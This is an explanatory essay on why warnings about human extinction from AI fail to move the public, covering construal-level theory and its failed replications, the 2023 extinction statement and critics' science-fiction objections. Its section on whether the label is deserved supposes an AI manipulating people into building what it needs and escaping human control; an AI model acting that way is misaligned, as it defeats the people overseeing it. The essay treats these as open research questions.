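# Near and far thinking in public persuasion about extinction risk from AI

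## What near and far thinking are, and why extinction by AI invites the far kind

Extinction risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. ("Existential risk" is a wider term that also covers outcomes where people survive but permanently lose control of their future.) Many people say that AI could end humanity, yet few treat the risk as pressing. This puzzles advocates, the people and organisations that try to persuade the public to take the risk seriously. One explanation from psychology is that people picture remote or hypothetical things, such as extinction, more abstractly than things close at hand.

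Suppose a manager tells an office worker that software may replace them next spring. The worker thinks about the rent, when the lease ends, and which former colleague might know of an opening. That evening, the worker hears on the news that AI may end humanity. This would be a far larger loss, and it would include the job, but the worker is likely to wonder instead whether humans are wise enough for their inventions, whether the speaker is a crank, or which film the scenario resembles.

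The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman built a theory around that difference. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) defines psychological distance as how far something feels from oneself, here and now. It has four dimensions: an event can be far off in time, far away in space, socially remote because it happens to people unlike oneself, or hypothetical because it may never happen.

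Construal level is how abstractly someone pictures an event. At a high level, people think about the gist and the "why", and at a low level, about the details and the "how". *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* recounts an example from the early research in which people who imagined moving into a new apartment next year were more inclined to think of "starting a new life", while people who imagined doing it tomorrow thought of packing boxes. Trope and Liberman distinguish distance, which concerns when, where, to whom and whether an event occurs, from construal, which concerns what occurs.

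They also explain why distance and abstract thinking should go together. Someone who plans to contact a friend in a year is more likely to keep that aim than a specific plan to e-mail her, since there may be no internet connection that day. The gist is therefore more useful than the details when thinking about distant matters. On this theory, people focus on the gist even when the details are certain, so students who know which room a lecture will be in should still give the room little thought while the lecture is months away. Abstract descriptions also make people think of more distant events, as when "having fun" brings to mind more remote occasions than "playing basketball outside". And one kind of distance suggests the others, so people expect unlikely events to happen far away, at some other time, to somebody else.

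### Extinction by AI on the four dimensions

The most obvious dimension is time. The office worker's job will go in spring, while a warning about extinction often comes with no date or a range of decades. But adding a near date may not make a warning more worrying. In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang (2025) reported an experiment with 2,440 American adults. In March 2024 they told three groups that experts predicted job-threatening AI by a particular year (2026, 2030 or 2060) and gave a fourth group no date. The warnings together raised worry about unemployment slightly, but only the 2060 version had a significant effect on its own, and support for policies such as retraining hardly changed. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the later date more credible. If so, an earlier date can bring a threat closer in time but also make it feel more distant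 by making it seem less likely. The office worker may likewise doubt the warning about spring.

Extinction by AI can seem physically distant, even though it would reach everywhere, because few people have seen the data centres where the machines stand and nothing on the listener's own street looks different. It can also seem socially distant because the victim is "humanity". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of how to talk to the public about AI, lists "the absence of self-referential anchors" among the barriers to engagement, meaning that listeners find nothing in the message that refers to themselves, as a sentence about "your job" would. Extinction can seem unlikely too, because no software has ever wiped out a species, and the argument that a future system might do so has several steps, each of which a listener can doubt.

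Of these four distances, a speaker can reduce the spatial and social ones through wording alone. Human extinction would include the listener and everyone nearby, so a speaker can say "you and your children" instead of "humanity" without changing the claim. How remote extinction seems in time and likelihood depends on what the listener believes about the facts, and a speaker needs evidence to change those beliefs.

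Extinction by AI is also abstract. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) describes imagining nuclear war as flames and charred cities, and engineered disease as sores and body bags. For AI, Carlsmith could think only of "um … nano-bots?" When Carlsmith asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, how to picture AI killing everyone, the answer was "whirling knives". A listener who can't picture how AI would kill people can think about the threat only at a high level of construal, which on Trope and Liberman's account makes it seem even farther away.

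*The mediating role of social distance*, a study of fear of COVID-19, cites earlier findings that people who feel closer to climate change, crime or terrorism also worry about them more. These findings are correlations, and worry may itself make a threat feel close. Most of the earlier studies also measured several kinds of distance at once, so they cannot show which kind accounts for the link with worry.

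### Hanson's "near" and "far"

Robin Hanson, an economist and blogger, applied the psychological theory to thinking about the future. Hanson's *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (2008) sorted the research into two lists and claimed that each item tends to bring the rest of its list to mind. LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, presents the lists under the names that stuck, "near" and "far", and adds that they may be the ends of a spectrum.

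| | Near mode | Far mode |
|---|---|---|
| Place, time, person | here, now, me, us | there, then, them |
| Events | likely, real and local; they break the trend | unlikely, hypothetical and global; they follow the trend |
| Picture | concrete, unstructured, full of incidental detail | abstract, schematic, stripped to the core |
| Action | safe and feasible | risky and desirable |
| Concerns | secondary, local | central, global, symbolic |
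| Other people | socially close, with changeable traits | socially distant, with fixed traits |
| Judgement | | confident predictions, polarised evaluations |

The last row shows that far mode differs from indifference. A person can hold a fierce and certain opinion about the end of the world in far mode, but on Hanson's lists that opinion would include little detail and little regard for what anyone could feasibly do. Hanson warned about overconfidence, because people who think about the distant future seem primed to see history as a march towards some global conflict, but granted that a bias towards seeing things a certain way "doesn't mean they aren't that way".

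Hanson's points so far mostly restate the psychologists' work, but *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, another Hanson post, adds a new claim. A social mind has to make good decisions and also look good to others. It has a detailed way of thinking that takes a lot of effort, which it does best to reserve for close things because those usually matter more, and a sparse, easier way for everything else. A person's opinion about some distant matter has few consequences for that person, but other people still judge them by it. Evolution could therefore save effort by letting far thinking favour whatever makes a good impression and leaving near thinking to get decisions right. The two would then give different answers to the same question, and people would seldom notice, since noticing would spoil the effect. Hanson suggests this would explain why people say they care about those who will live in the distant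 future but save no money for them, and why they value particular foreign-born associates while opposing immigration.

Hanson's argument predicts that people will sincerely call extinction a grave matter and then do nothing about it. Trope and Liberman's theory predicts only that they will think about it abstractly. Hanson supports his addition with evolutionary reasoning and everyday puzzles, but no experiment, and the puzzles could have other explanations. One puzzle is why people who say they want to lose weight don't eat less; a reader replied under the post that dieters are usually well aware of the conflict. A simpler explanation for doing nothing about AI is that one citizen can do very little about it.

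Hanson also judged far thinking more harshly than the psychologists did. Trope and Liberman connect it with planning, language and the widening of human horizons. In *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson agrees that civilisation needs it, but calls far minds "more deluded and hypocritical".

### Yudkowsky's "separate magisterium"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of extinction by AI, described something similar before Hanson's posts. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, ends by discussing death tolls well beyond the tens of millions killed in the worst wars and epidemics on record. At that scale, and above all when the whole species is involved, people seem to switch to "a different mode of thinking" and place the matter in a "separate magisterium", a domain with its own rules. Someone who would never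 harm a child may say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people react more to descriptions of events than to the events. The extinction of humanity includes the death of one's own family, but the phrase comes from novels and philosophy books, and people respond to it as they would to a novel.

Yudkowsky's idea of a magisterium overlaps with construal-level theory but differs from it. A magisterium is a category, whereas distance comes in degrees and a speaker can reduce it. A story full of close, concrete detail can still be fiction, as most disaster films are. If Yudkowsky is right, vivid detail may fail to make a warning feel real.

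Yudkowsky called the remark "an anecdotal observation" and noted that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk. Researchers have since done some. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports experiments with news headlines and includes a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which survey items vary together. Existential risks from AI fell into one group, and immediate risks, which people already face or expect soon, such as job loss or loss of privacy, fell into another. People do seem to view extinction separately from immediate risks, but this is weak support for a separate mode of thinking. Questions about crime and questions about pensions would presumably fall into separate groups too, and that wouldn't show that people use a different mode of thinking for pensions.

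Most of Yudkowsky's chapter deals with better-documented errors, two of which could explain the neglect of extinction without appealing to distance. One is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Yudkowsky cites research in which people wrongly rated homicide a more common cause of death than diabetes, and in which such errors closely tracked what newspapers chose to report. Nobody can recall an extinction of humanity, and remembering smaller disasters doesn't always help, since people on flood plains tend to treat the floods they remember as the upper limit of what can happen.

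Scope neglect means that people's feelings do not grow with the number of victims. In one study, three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. If the same pattern holds, a warning that AI will kill eight billion people will stir little more feeling than a warning that it will kill a million.

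Salience, by contrast, is how high people rank an issue among the problems that matter to them, not whether they are worried when asked about it. A voter may tell a pollster that AI is very worrying but, when asked for the country's most important problems, name only prices, housing and health care.

### Three things that "feels far" can mean

People who say that extinction by AI "feels far" may have heard at least some of the argument and concluded that extinction is unlikely. In the theory's terms, an unlikely event is distant on the hypothetical dimension, but it would be presumptuous to call their view a quirk of far mode when it may be a considered judgement about the evidence. Yudkowsky warns against accusing an opponent of a psychological error before showing where the opponent has the facts wrong.

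Others accept that AI may well end humanity, but expect it to happen after they have retired or died. Carlsmith uses the example of one's own death: everyone knows it will come "someday", and then a doctor reads the scans and gives an estimate in months. People who expect extinction to come late lack a reason to act now. A credible early date could give them one, though Menon and Zhang's result suggests that it is hard to make such a date credible.

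People can also believe in the risk without feeling it. When Carlsmith first heard of AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, Carlsmith laughed and asked about the film *I, Robot*. Reading and conversation later made the argument seem strong, but the danger still "didn't feel real". Carlsmith met many others working on the problem who were convinced by the argument but still had a gut expectation that life would go on as normal. For a time Carlsmith took this as a sign that the argument might be wrong, since gut feeling sometimes picks up what reasoning misses. Carlsmith later gave it less weight, partly because of a remark by the AI researcher Katja Grace, quoted in Carlsmith's account, that abstraction comes from how a person pictures an event, and that the Second World War was also abstract in 1935.

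A person who expects extinction late may also fail to feel it, and both can change at once, as when Carlsmith's patient with the scans learns a date and begins to feel the fact. Researchers can still distinguish doubt, a late expected date and missing feeling by asking people how probable extinction is, when it might come and how much they worry about it. Someone who answers "likely", "within ten years" and "not very worried" believes in the risk but doesn't feel it. With a poll that measures only worry, researchers can't distinguish that person from someone who thinks the whole idea is nonsense.

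## How well the experiments on distance and abstraction have held up

The far-mode explanation of why people neglect extinction by AI depends on the claim that distance makes people think abstractly. Psychologists have tested that claim since the late 1990s, mostly on students and mostly with everyday events.

### The founding experiments

*The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal* (Liberman, Sagristano and Trope, 2002) reported four experiments. In the first, 84 students at New York University imagined a camping trip, a move to a new apartment, a yard sale and a friend's visit to the city. Some imagined these events happening within days, others in the following year. For each event, they sorted 38 things, such as a tent, matches and hot dogs for the camping trip, into as many groups as they thought right. Someone who puts hot dogs, potato chips and beer together is using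 a broader category than someone who separates the food from the drink, so the researchers took fewer groups as a sign of more abstract thinking. The students made an average of 7.06 groups for the near events and 5.90 for the distant ones, though the difference for the apartment move was small enough to be chance.

Psychologists express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much individual scores vary, to compare them across studies. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.8 SD is a large one. The sorting result is about 0.8 SD, assuming the two groups of students were of similar size.

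The other three experiments measured abstraction less directly. In one, 160 Columbia students imagined a good or bad day, either tomorrow or a year away, and rated the events they expected that day from −3 to 3. Good days a year away were rated slightly better than good days tomorrow (2.49 against 2.25), and bad days slightly worse. The events within each distant day were also more alike, as if the students had pictured a typical day and left out small annoyances or consolations. But students asked about next year may have imagined the best or worst day of the whole year. To avoid this problem, the researchers gave 64 Indiana University students a fixed list of 31 tasks, such as getting enough sleep, and asked how well they would cope next week or in a week a year away. Ratings again varied less for the distant week. In the last experiment, 214 students rated how much they would like various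 activities, events and meetings, soon or months later. A two-dimensional model accounted for 56% of the variation in ratings of distant daily activities and 40% for near ones. This suggests that preferences about the distant future are simpler, but the researchers reported no significance test for the comparison.

Students may also just put less effort into distant events. Liberman and colleagues replied that students had listed as many events for a day a year away as for tomorrow.

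Extinction by AI is distant partly because it seems improbable, and nearly all the evidence that improbability works like distance came from a single 2006 paper by Wakslak, Trope, Liberman and Alony. *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2006 paper's seven experiments. In one of them, 20 people learned that they had either a 95% or a 5% chance of having to perform a task. They then watched a five-minute video of a woman performing it and pressed a key whenever one meaningful action ended and another began. The 95% group divided the video into 49.4 actions on average, and the 5% group into 14.8. The effect was very large, at 1.54 SD, but with only 20 people the confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 2.50.

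### Pooled results and publication bias

*The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) pooled 267 experiments from 106 papers in two meta-analyses. On average, distance raised abstraction by 0.475 standard deviations across 125 studies. It also changed people's evaluations, predictions and behaviour in the direction the theory predicts, by an average of 0.526 standard deviations across 179 studies. Laboratories with no ties to Trope or Liberman, who founded the theory, found effects as large as those found by the pair and their associates.

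An average like this can still be far too high because of publication bias. Researchers prefer to submit, and journals prefer to print, studies that found an effect, and the distortion is worst when studies are small. In an experiment with 35 people in each of two groups, the difference between the groups has to reach nearly half an SD to count as statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.1 SD, most such experiments would find no significant effect and go unpublished, while a few would find half an SD by luck and be published. Averaging the published ones would then give a medium-sized effect.

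Soderberg and colleagues checked for publication bias by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, the imprecise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but some with small effects seemed to be missing. Adding 39 imaginary studies to restore the balance lowered the effect on abstraction to 0.299 SD, and a similar correction lowered the effect on evaluations, predictions and behaviour to 0.383 SD. They preferred their uncorrected figures, partly because unreliable measures would have lowered the average.

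Even the corrected figures may be too high. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes how Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses on 15 psychological topics with later replications run in many laboratories. The effects in the meta-analyses were nearly three times as large on average, and the usual corrections, including the one Soderberg and colleagues used, did little to close the gap. However, the same paper cites a survey of medicine and psychology in which publication bias was generally mild, so dividing every published effect by three would not be a reliable correction.

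Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed Soderberg's data with a newer method, which averages over several models of how bias might have arisen. According to *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025), they found an effect of distance on abstraction close to zero, and far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should produce. But *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on Replication Index, a blog about the reliability of psychological research, warns that the method's starting assumptions pull estimates towards zero, so a result near zero doesn't prove that an effect is absent. The blog is also critical of the theory, and had earlier published *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022). A better answer required new experiments with many more people.

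### The replications

Calderon and colleagues began with likelihood, reporting in 2020 that they had repeated the video experiment with 115 people in Sweden. Participants who were unlikely to do the task marked 6.8 actions and those who were likely to do it marked 6.1, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The original video no longer existed, and viewers of the new one marked far fewer actions than the first participants had, perhaps because it contained fewer.

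That doubt does not apply to their second experiment, which used the original pictures. Participants had to recognise objects in fragmentary or snowy images, which requires abstracting a whole from its parts. In 2006, with 34 people, Wakslak's team had found that participants did better on whichever test they thought they were unlikely to take. Calderon and colleagues tested 120 people and found no such advantage. They also examined seven earlier results on likelihood. A real effect should produce many results well below the 5% threshold for statistical significance, but five of the seven lay between 2.5% and 5%. This clustering suggests that researchers had selected or adjusted their results.

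The largest test is the Construal Level International Multilab Replication project, in which 78 laboratories collected data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each person took part in one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance. All four used the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire in which people choose between a concrete and an abstract description of an action. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house".

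The experiment on time repeated a 1998 study in which 32 people imagined doing 19 such things tomorrow or next year. The one on space repeated a 2006 study in which 68 New York students imagined having moved to an apartment 3 miles or 3,000 miles away. The project found no suitable studies to repeat for the other two, so it designed new experiments on the same pattern. In one, participants imagined the actions of someone much like themselves or very unlike them. In the other, they imagined helping a friend who had a 95% or a 5% chance of moving house. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with positive numbers where distance made people think more abstractly.

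| Kind of distance | Original study | Multilab project | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Social | none | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |
| Likelihood | none | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |

Moving the actions from tomorrow to next year raised the number of abstract choices from 9.09 to 9.41 out of 19. A researcher would need nearly 5,000 participants for a good chance of detecting an effect that small, and the median earlier experiment had 70. The negative result for social distance came from a flaw in the questionnaire. Its abstract descriptions tend to sound nicer, and people chose the nicer descriptions for someone like themselves. Once Calderon and colleagues corrected for this, the effect of social distance vanished and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12 standard deviations.

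*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the project, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, people reading in a foreign language, poor translations, and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. Some of these objections seem weak given the project's data. About 17% of participants could not correctly recall what they had imagined, but excluding them left the estimated effect of time at 0.08 SD, though the margin of error then just included zero. The effects also did not detectably vary by country or language, and participants rated next year as about one SD farther away than tomorrow. The commentary objects that such ratings did not check the actual manipulations, and participants did rate an experiment other than their own. Its more useful contribution is a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both of which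 find an effect of time on abstraction.

The project also relied on one questionnaire, which covers "why" against "how" but not the breadth of categories, so it didn't include the task of sorting camping gear. Calderon and colleagues chose this questionnaire after trying out five measures by telling people outright to think abstractly or concretely. Only this one registered the difference as intended on a computer. A theory might still fail on one measure and succeed on others, but SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, makes that defence harder. It repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with samples 2.5 times as large, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen failed to replicate, and the average effect was below about 0.2 SD.

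The evidence for a real effect on abstraction is therefore strongest for time, though the effect is probably very small. An earlier large experiment by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood also found an effect of time in the expected direction, but it was much smaller than the original. The best estimates for space and likelihood can't be distinguished from zero. *Construal Level Theory and Spatial Distance*, a review article, reports growing evidence for the reverse link, from abstract thinking to a feeling of distance, which the multilab project did not test.

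None of this research measured how people think about a catastrophe decades away. Nearly all the experiments on time that Soderberg and colleagues pooled compared dates within a single year. Within that range, longer gaps went with larger effects, so the effect might be larger over thirty years than over one, or it might level off.

### Closeness and action

Even if distance did make people think abstractly, it would not follow that people act once a threat feels close, and the theory never said that they would. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman predict that distance gives more weight to the value people attach to the abstract description of an event, and less to the value of its details. In their example of a charitable act, "helping another person" sounds better than handing a dollar to a homeless person in the subway at night, so the act should appeal more when it is further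 off. By the same reasoning, "protecting humanity" may appeal to someone who doesn't want to spend an evening writing to a legislator, and an advocate who makes the danger feel close usually makes that work feel close too.

The evidence that distance strengthens the influence of ideals is mixed. Eyal, Liberman and Trope found in 2008 that people judged wrongs more harshly and good deeds more favourably from a distance, but Gong and Medin later found the opposite. Žeželj and Jokić then ran four larger replications, reported in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. They found no systematic effect of distance in time, but did find an effect of social distance like the one Eyal's team had found.

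The multilab project did not test whether distance affects judgement or behaviour. But Calderon and colleagues ask how distance could change behaviour by half a standard deviation through abstraction if it hardly changes abstraction. Either publication bias inflated the behavioural results too, or distance affects behaviour in some other way. For climate change, *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* finds little evidence that making the problem feel closer is enough to prompt action.

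### Far mode as a description and as a cause

The failed replications cast doubt on one part of the theory, the claim that people think about distant events in outline even when they know the details, like the students who already know their lecture room. In the experiments, both groups get the same information and only the distance differs. The effect of that difference has turned out to be tiny or absent.

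People also think in outline when they lack details, and the replications don't affect that explanation. Most people have no details about how AI would cause extinction, and Carlsmith's "whirling knives" suggest that specialists may have few to offer.

"Far mode" is therefore still a useful description of how many people talk about extinction, in general and symbolic terms with little thought for what anyone could do. There is much less support for the claim that far mode causes them to talk this way. The link from distance to abstraction was among the best-studied links on Hanson's lists. These tests did not cover Hanson's further idea that far thinking serves to make a good impression.

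How advocates should talk about extinction depends on which of the two readings is right. If extinction seems abstract because it is distant, giving a nearer date or mentioning the listener's children should help people picture it. If people picture it vaguely because they know of no plausible way it could happen, a speaker has to explain how it could, in enough detail for the listener to follow and believe the explanation.

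## The 2023 extinction statement and the science-fiction label

The best-known public warning that AI could cause human extinction did not explain how that could happen. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

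More than 350 people signed the statement, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, who shared the award and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. Neither did Meta's other leaders, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted.

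### Why the statement was so short

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted a text that experts could sign even if they disagreed about the specific dangers or the remedies. He told Roose that a menu of 30 possible policies "dilutes the message". He also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that "people might object to small details" in a longer statement. Hendrycks thought many researchers shared the worry but voiced it only in private. The Center said in its announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that it hoped to make the subject easier to discuss.

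An earlier, longer letter had already run into the problem Hendrycks wanted to avoid. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called for a six-month pause in developing AI models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time. More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but few came from the leading AI companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. The letter also mixed near and distant dangers. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* quotes its four questions. The first two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and the last two are about "non-human minds" that might replace people and the loss of control over civilisation.

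The May statement left out the near dangers and gave no date, policy or description of what AI would do. Readers could picture only the pandemics and nuclear war it mentioned. Hendrycks used the comparison in the press release, saying that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". Meyer suspected that the vagueness suited company heads because it made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything.

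The statement also let people sign without believing in the risk. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then saw the headlines about extinction and wrote a post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, to explain. He denied that AI threatens human extinction at all. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, and admitted he had overlooked the word "extinction". He is only one of hundreds of signatories, but his case shows that the list can't serve as a count of experts who expected or feared extinction.

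The statement succeeded in getting the subject discussed. *AI #14*, a newsletter published that week, remarked that "no one laughed" this time when the question of extinction came up at the White House. In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026).

### Overpopulation on Mars and the Terminator

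Critics had been calling the danger remote for years. The best-known comparison came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and worked on it at Google before joining the Chinese search company Baidu. In Fusion's *The case against killer robots* (2015), an interview that Splinter republished, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the comparison at a conference a year later, adding that he had no objection to committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

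Ng's comparison is about distance in time. In the interview he granted that Mars might one day be overpopulated and that an AI might one day turn evil, perhaps in hundreds or thousands of years. He argued that nobody could do useful work on such a problem yet, whereas the effect of AI on jobs was already a concern. This argument depends on the danger being far off, and by 2023, Roose reported, some people believed that AI could cause disruption across society within a few years.

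The statement changed Ng's argument. He had previously been answering people like Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who did not build AI systems, but now the warning came from Hinton and Bengio, whom he respected. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to his readers the following week, Ng no longer mentioned Mars or centuries. "I don't understand how it can lead to human extinction," he wrote, and he promised to talk to people who might be able to explain. The signatories' reputations had persuaded him to ask how AI could cause extinction, but the statement included no explanation.

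Other critics compared the warnings to films. Two weeks before the statement, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, cautioned readers about science fiction "dressed up as science". The linguist Emily Bender, whom Meyer quotes, wrote on Twitter that people should worry about the harm companies do in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet". Skynet is the computer system in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity. It is the usual reference for journalists, and it was for members of the public in later focus groups.

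The science-fiction label can also lead people to dismiss less extreme warnings. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who once argued that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable, later came to worry about AI. His *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) describes "entirely reasonable researchers" who hear the argument about extinction, think it sounds like dystopian fiction, and then also dismiss risks that may be only a few years away, such as automated fraud and mass surveillance. If these researchers are typical, people who campaign against such harms have a reason to want advocates to stop warning about extinction.

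### Whether the label is deserved

A film with the same plot as a warning is not evidence against the warning. *Contagion*, a film about a global pandemic, came out in 2011, nine years before COVID-19 spread around the world. The better critics object instead that advocates describe a clever machine and then human extinction without explaining how one leads to the other, which a scientist, unlike a screenwriter, must do. Roose noted the same gap in a news report, writing that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining" how AI would cause such large disruptions.

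*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, considers how AI could cause human extinction and concludes that this is very unlikely. They argue that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing the environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, since people supply its electricity and chips. It could do without people only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories. It could not hunt people unless someone gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, and its effect on the climate depends on how much computing people choose to build. Each of these developments would be a "checkpoint", visible in advance, at which people could step in.

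The argument is strong against the idea that intelligence alone would let a machine kill everyone, but weaker against the idea that a machine could persuade people to build or deploy what it needs. Richards and colleagues raise that possibility and answer that society should teach people to resist manipulation by AI, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent e-mails. That might not be enough against a system that is, by assumption, better than humans at almost every mental task. Checkpoints also protect people only if people stop at them, and competing companies have reasons to continue.

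Bareis and colleagues looked for the missing steps in academic journals by searching two large databases for articles on existential risk from AI. They found 233 entries and kept 81 after removing duplicates and articles that were not mainly about the subject. These articles made many bold claims with little support, and few discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would depend on. Bareis and colleagues use the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's phrase "radical foreshortening of the conditional" for one common fault, in which a writer starts with "if machines escape human control" and soon discusses what must be done as though the "if" no longer mattered. The review covers only peer-reviewed work, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so it may miss some of the most detailed arguments.

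Experts who argue about extinction mostly disagree about what would happen between the present and that outcome. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They identified 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Opposing guests rarely disagreed about present facts. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed on AI's current abilities and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast those abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Someone who calls the risk science fiction may be taking LeCun's side on those two points without arguing for it.

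### The distraction objection

Many critics in 2023 added that the warnings did harm even if they were partly right. On the day of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If they thought the danger was further off and depended on an unforeseeable scientific advance, it was less urgent than the harm AI was already doing, which people could reduce now. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories held the second view. They also thought that a reckless or malicious person using AI would become dangerous well before AI did by itself, and that the regulations the industry's leaders proposed would strengthen those leaders' own power.

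The Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* claimed that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and drives nations to compete, which helps technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. Ng's letter argued that the time officials spend on preventing AI from launching nuclear weapons leaves them less time for privacy and competition law.

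In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial with a rule from risk management, that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the space shuttle *Challenger*'s seals fail, but managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Price roughly estimates that commercial aviation has one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggests that rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everybody. Anyone who dismisses the warnings would have to show that the danger is smaller than that, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to do so.

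Price's rule is a good answer to people who dismiss the risk because it sounds far-fetched. It is a weaker answer to Lazar and colleagues, who accept that the risk exists and deny only that it should come first. But their dilemma has a gap, since a danger that is years away can still be urgent if preparing for it takes years. Price makes a similar point by quoting two researchers on how decisions about technology now can limit later choices.

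In response to the charge that talk of extinction feeds investment, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT impressed investors, and the resulting rush to build AI then made more people worry about extinction. It also questions whether extra investment would necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

### Charismatic threats

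Yudkowsky feared that people respond to the extinction of humanity as they would to a novel, and so take it too lightly. Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that fiction instead makes people worry about AI too much.

Agar and Vilaça start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of charisma, the quality that makes people treat a leader as exceptional, even superhuman. They extend the idea to threats, much as conservationists speak of charismatic animals. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered. In this comparison, Skynet is the tiger and climate change is closer to the mole-rat, because it mostly looks like bad weather to people in rich countries.

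Agar and Vilaça combine this with a claim by the psychologist Elke Weber that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that more concern about one danger leaves less for the others. They say changes in concern can have an intrinsic cause, meaning new evidence about the danger, or an extrinsic one, such as a good film. The television series *The Last of Us* made viewers wonder whether a parasitic fungus could take over human beings, although no species in its genus infects any mammal. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT's abilities were a reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, but they attribute part of the increase in concern to Skynet.

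Agar and Vilaça have no data on how much people worry about AI or how much of that worry comes from films. They also decline to estimate how much worry superintelligence deserves, and without such an estimate nobody can say that people worry too much. An extrinsic cause of worry need not mislead people. Agar and Vilaça report a referee's suggestion that *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film about a sudden ice age, may have brought concern about climate change closer to the right level, even though climate scientists don't take its plot seriously.

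Agar and Vilaça could still be right about attention and Yudkowsky about belief. Most people have seen or heard of *The Terminator*, so a machine uprising comes easily to mind, and the availability heuristic should make it seem more likely. But people also know that they got the idea from a film, which gives them a reason to discount it. A journalist who brings up Skynet in an interview about AI draws attention to extinction but also associates it with fiction. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to measure how often people think about the risk separately from how likely they consider it.

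### The Zurich experiments

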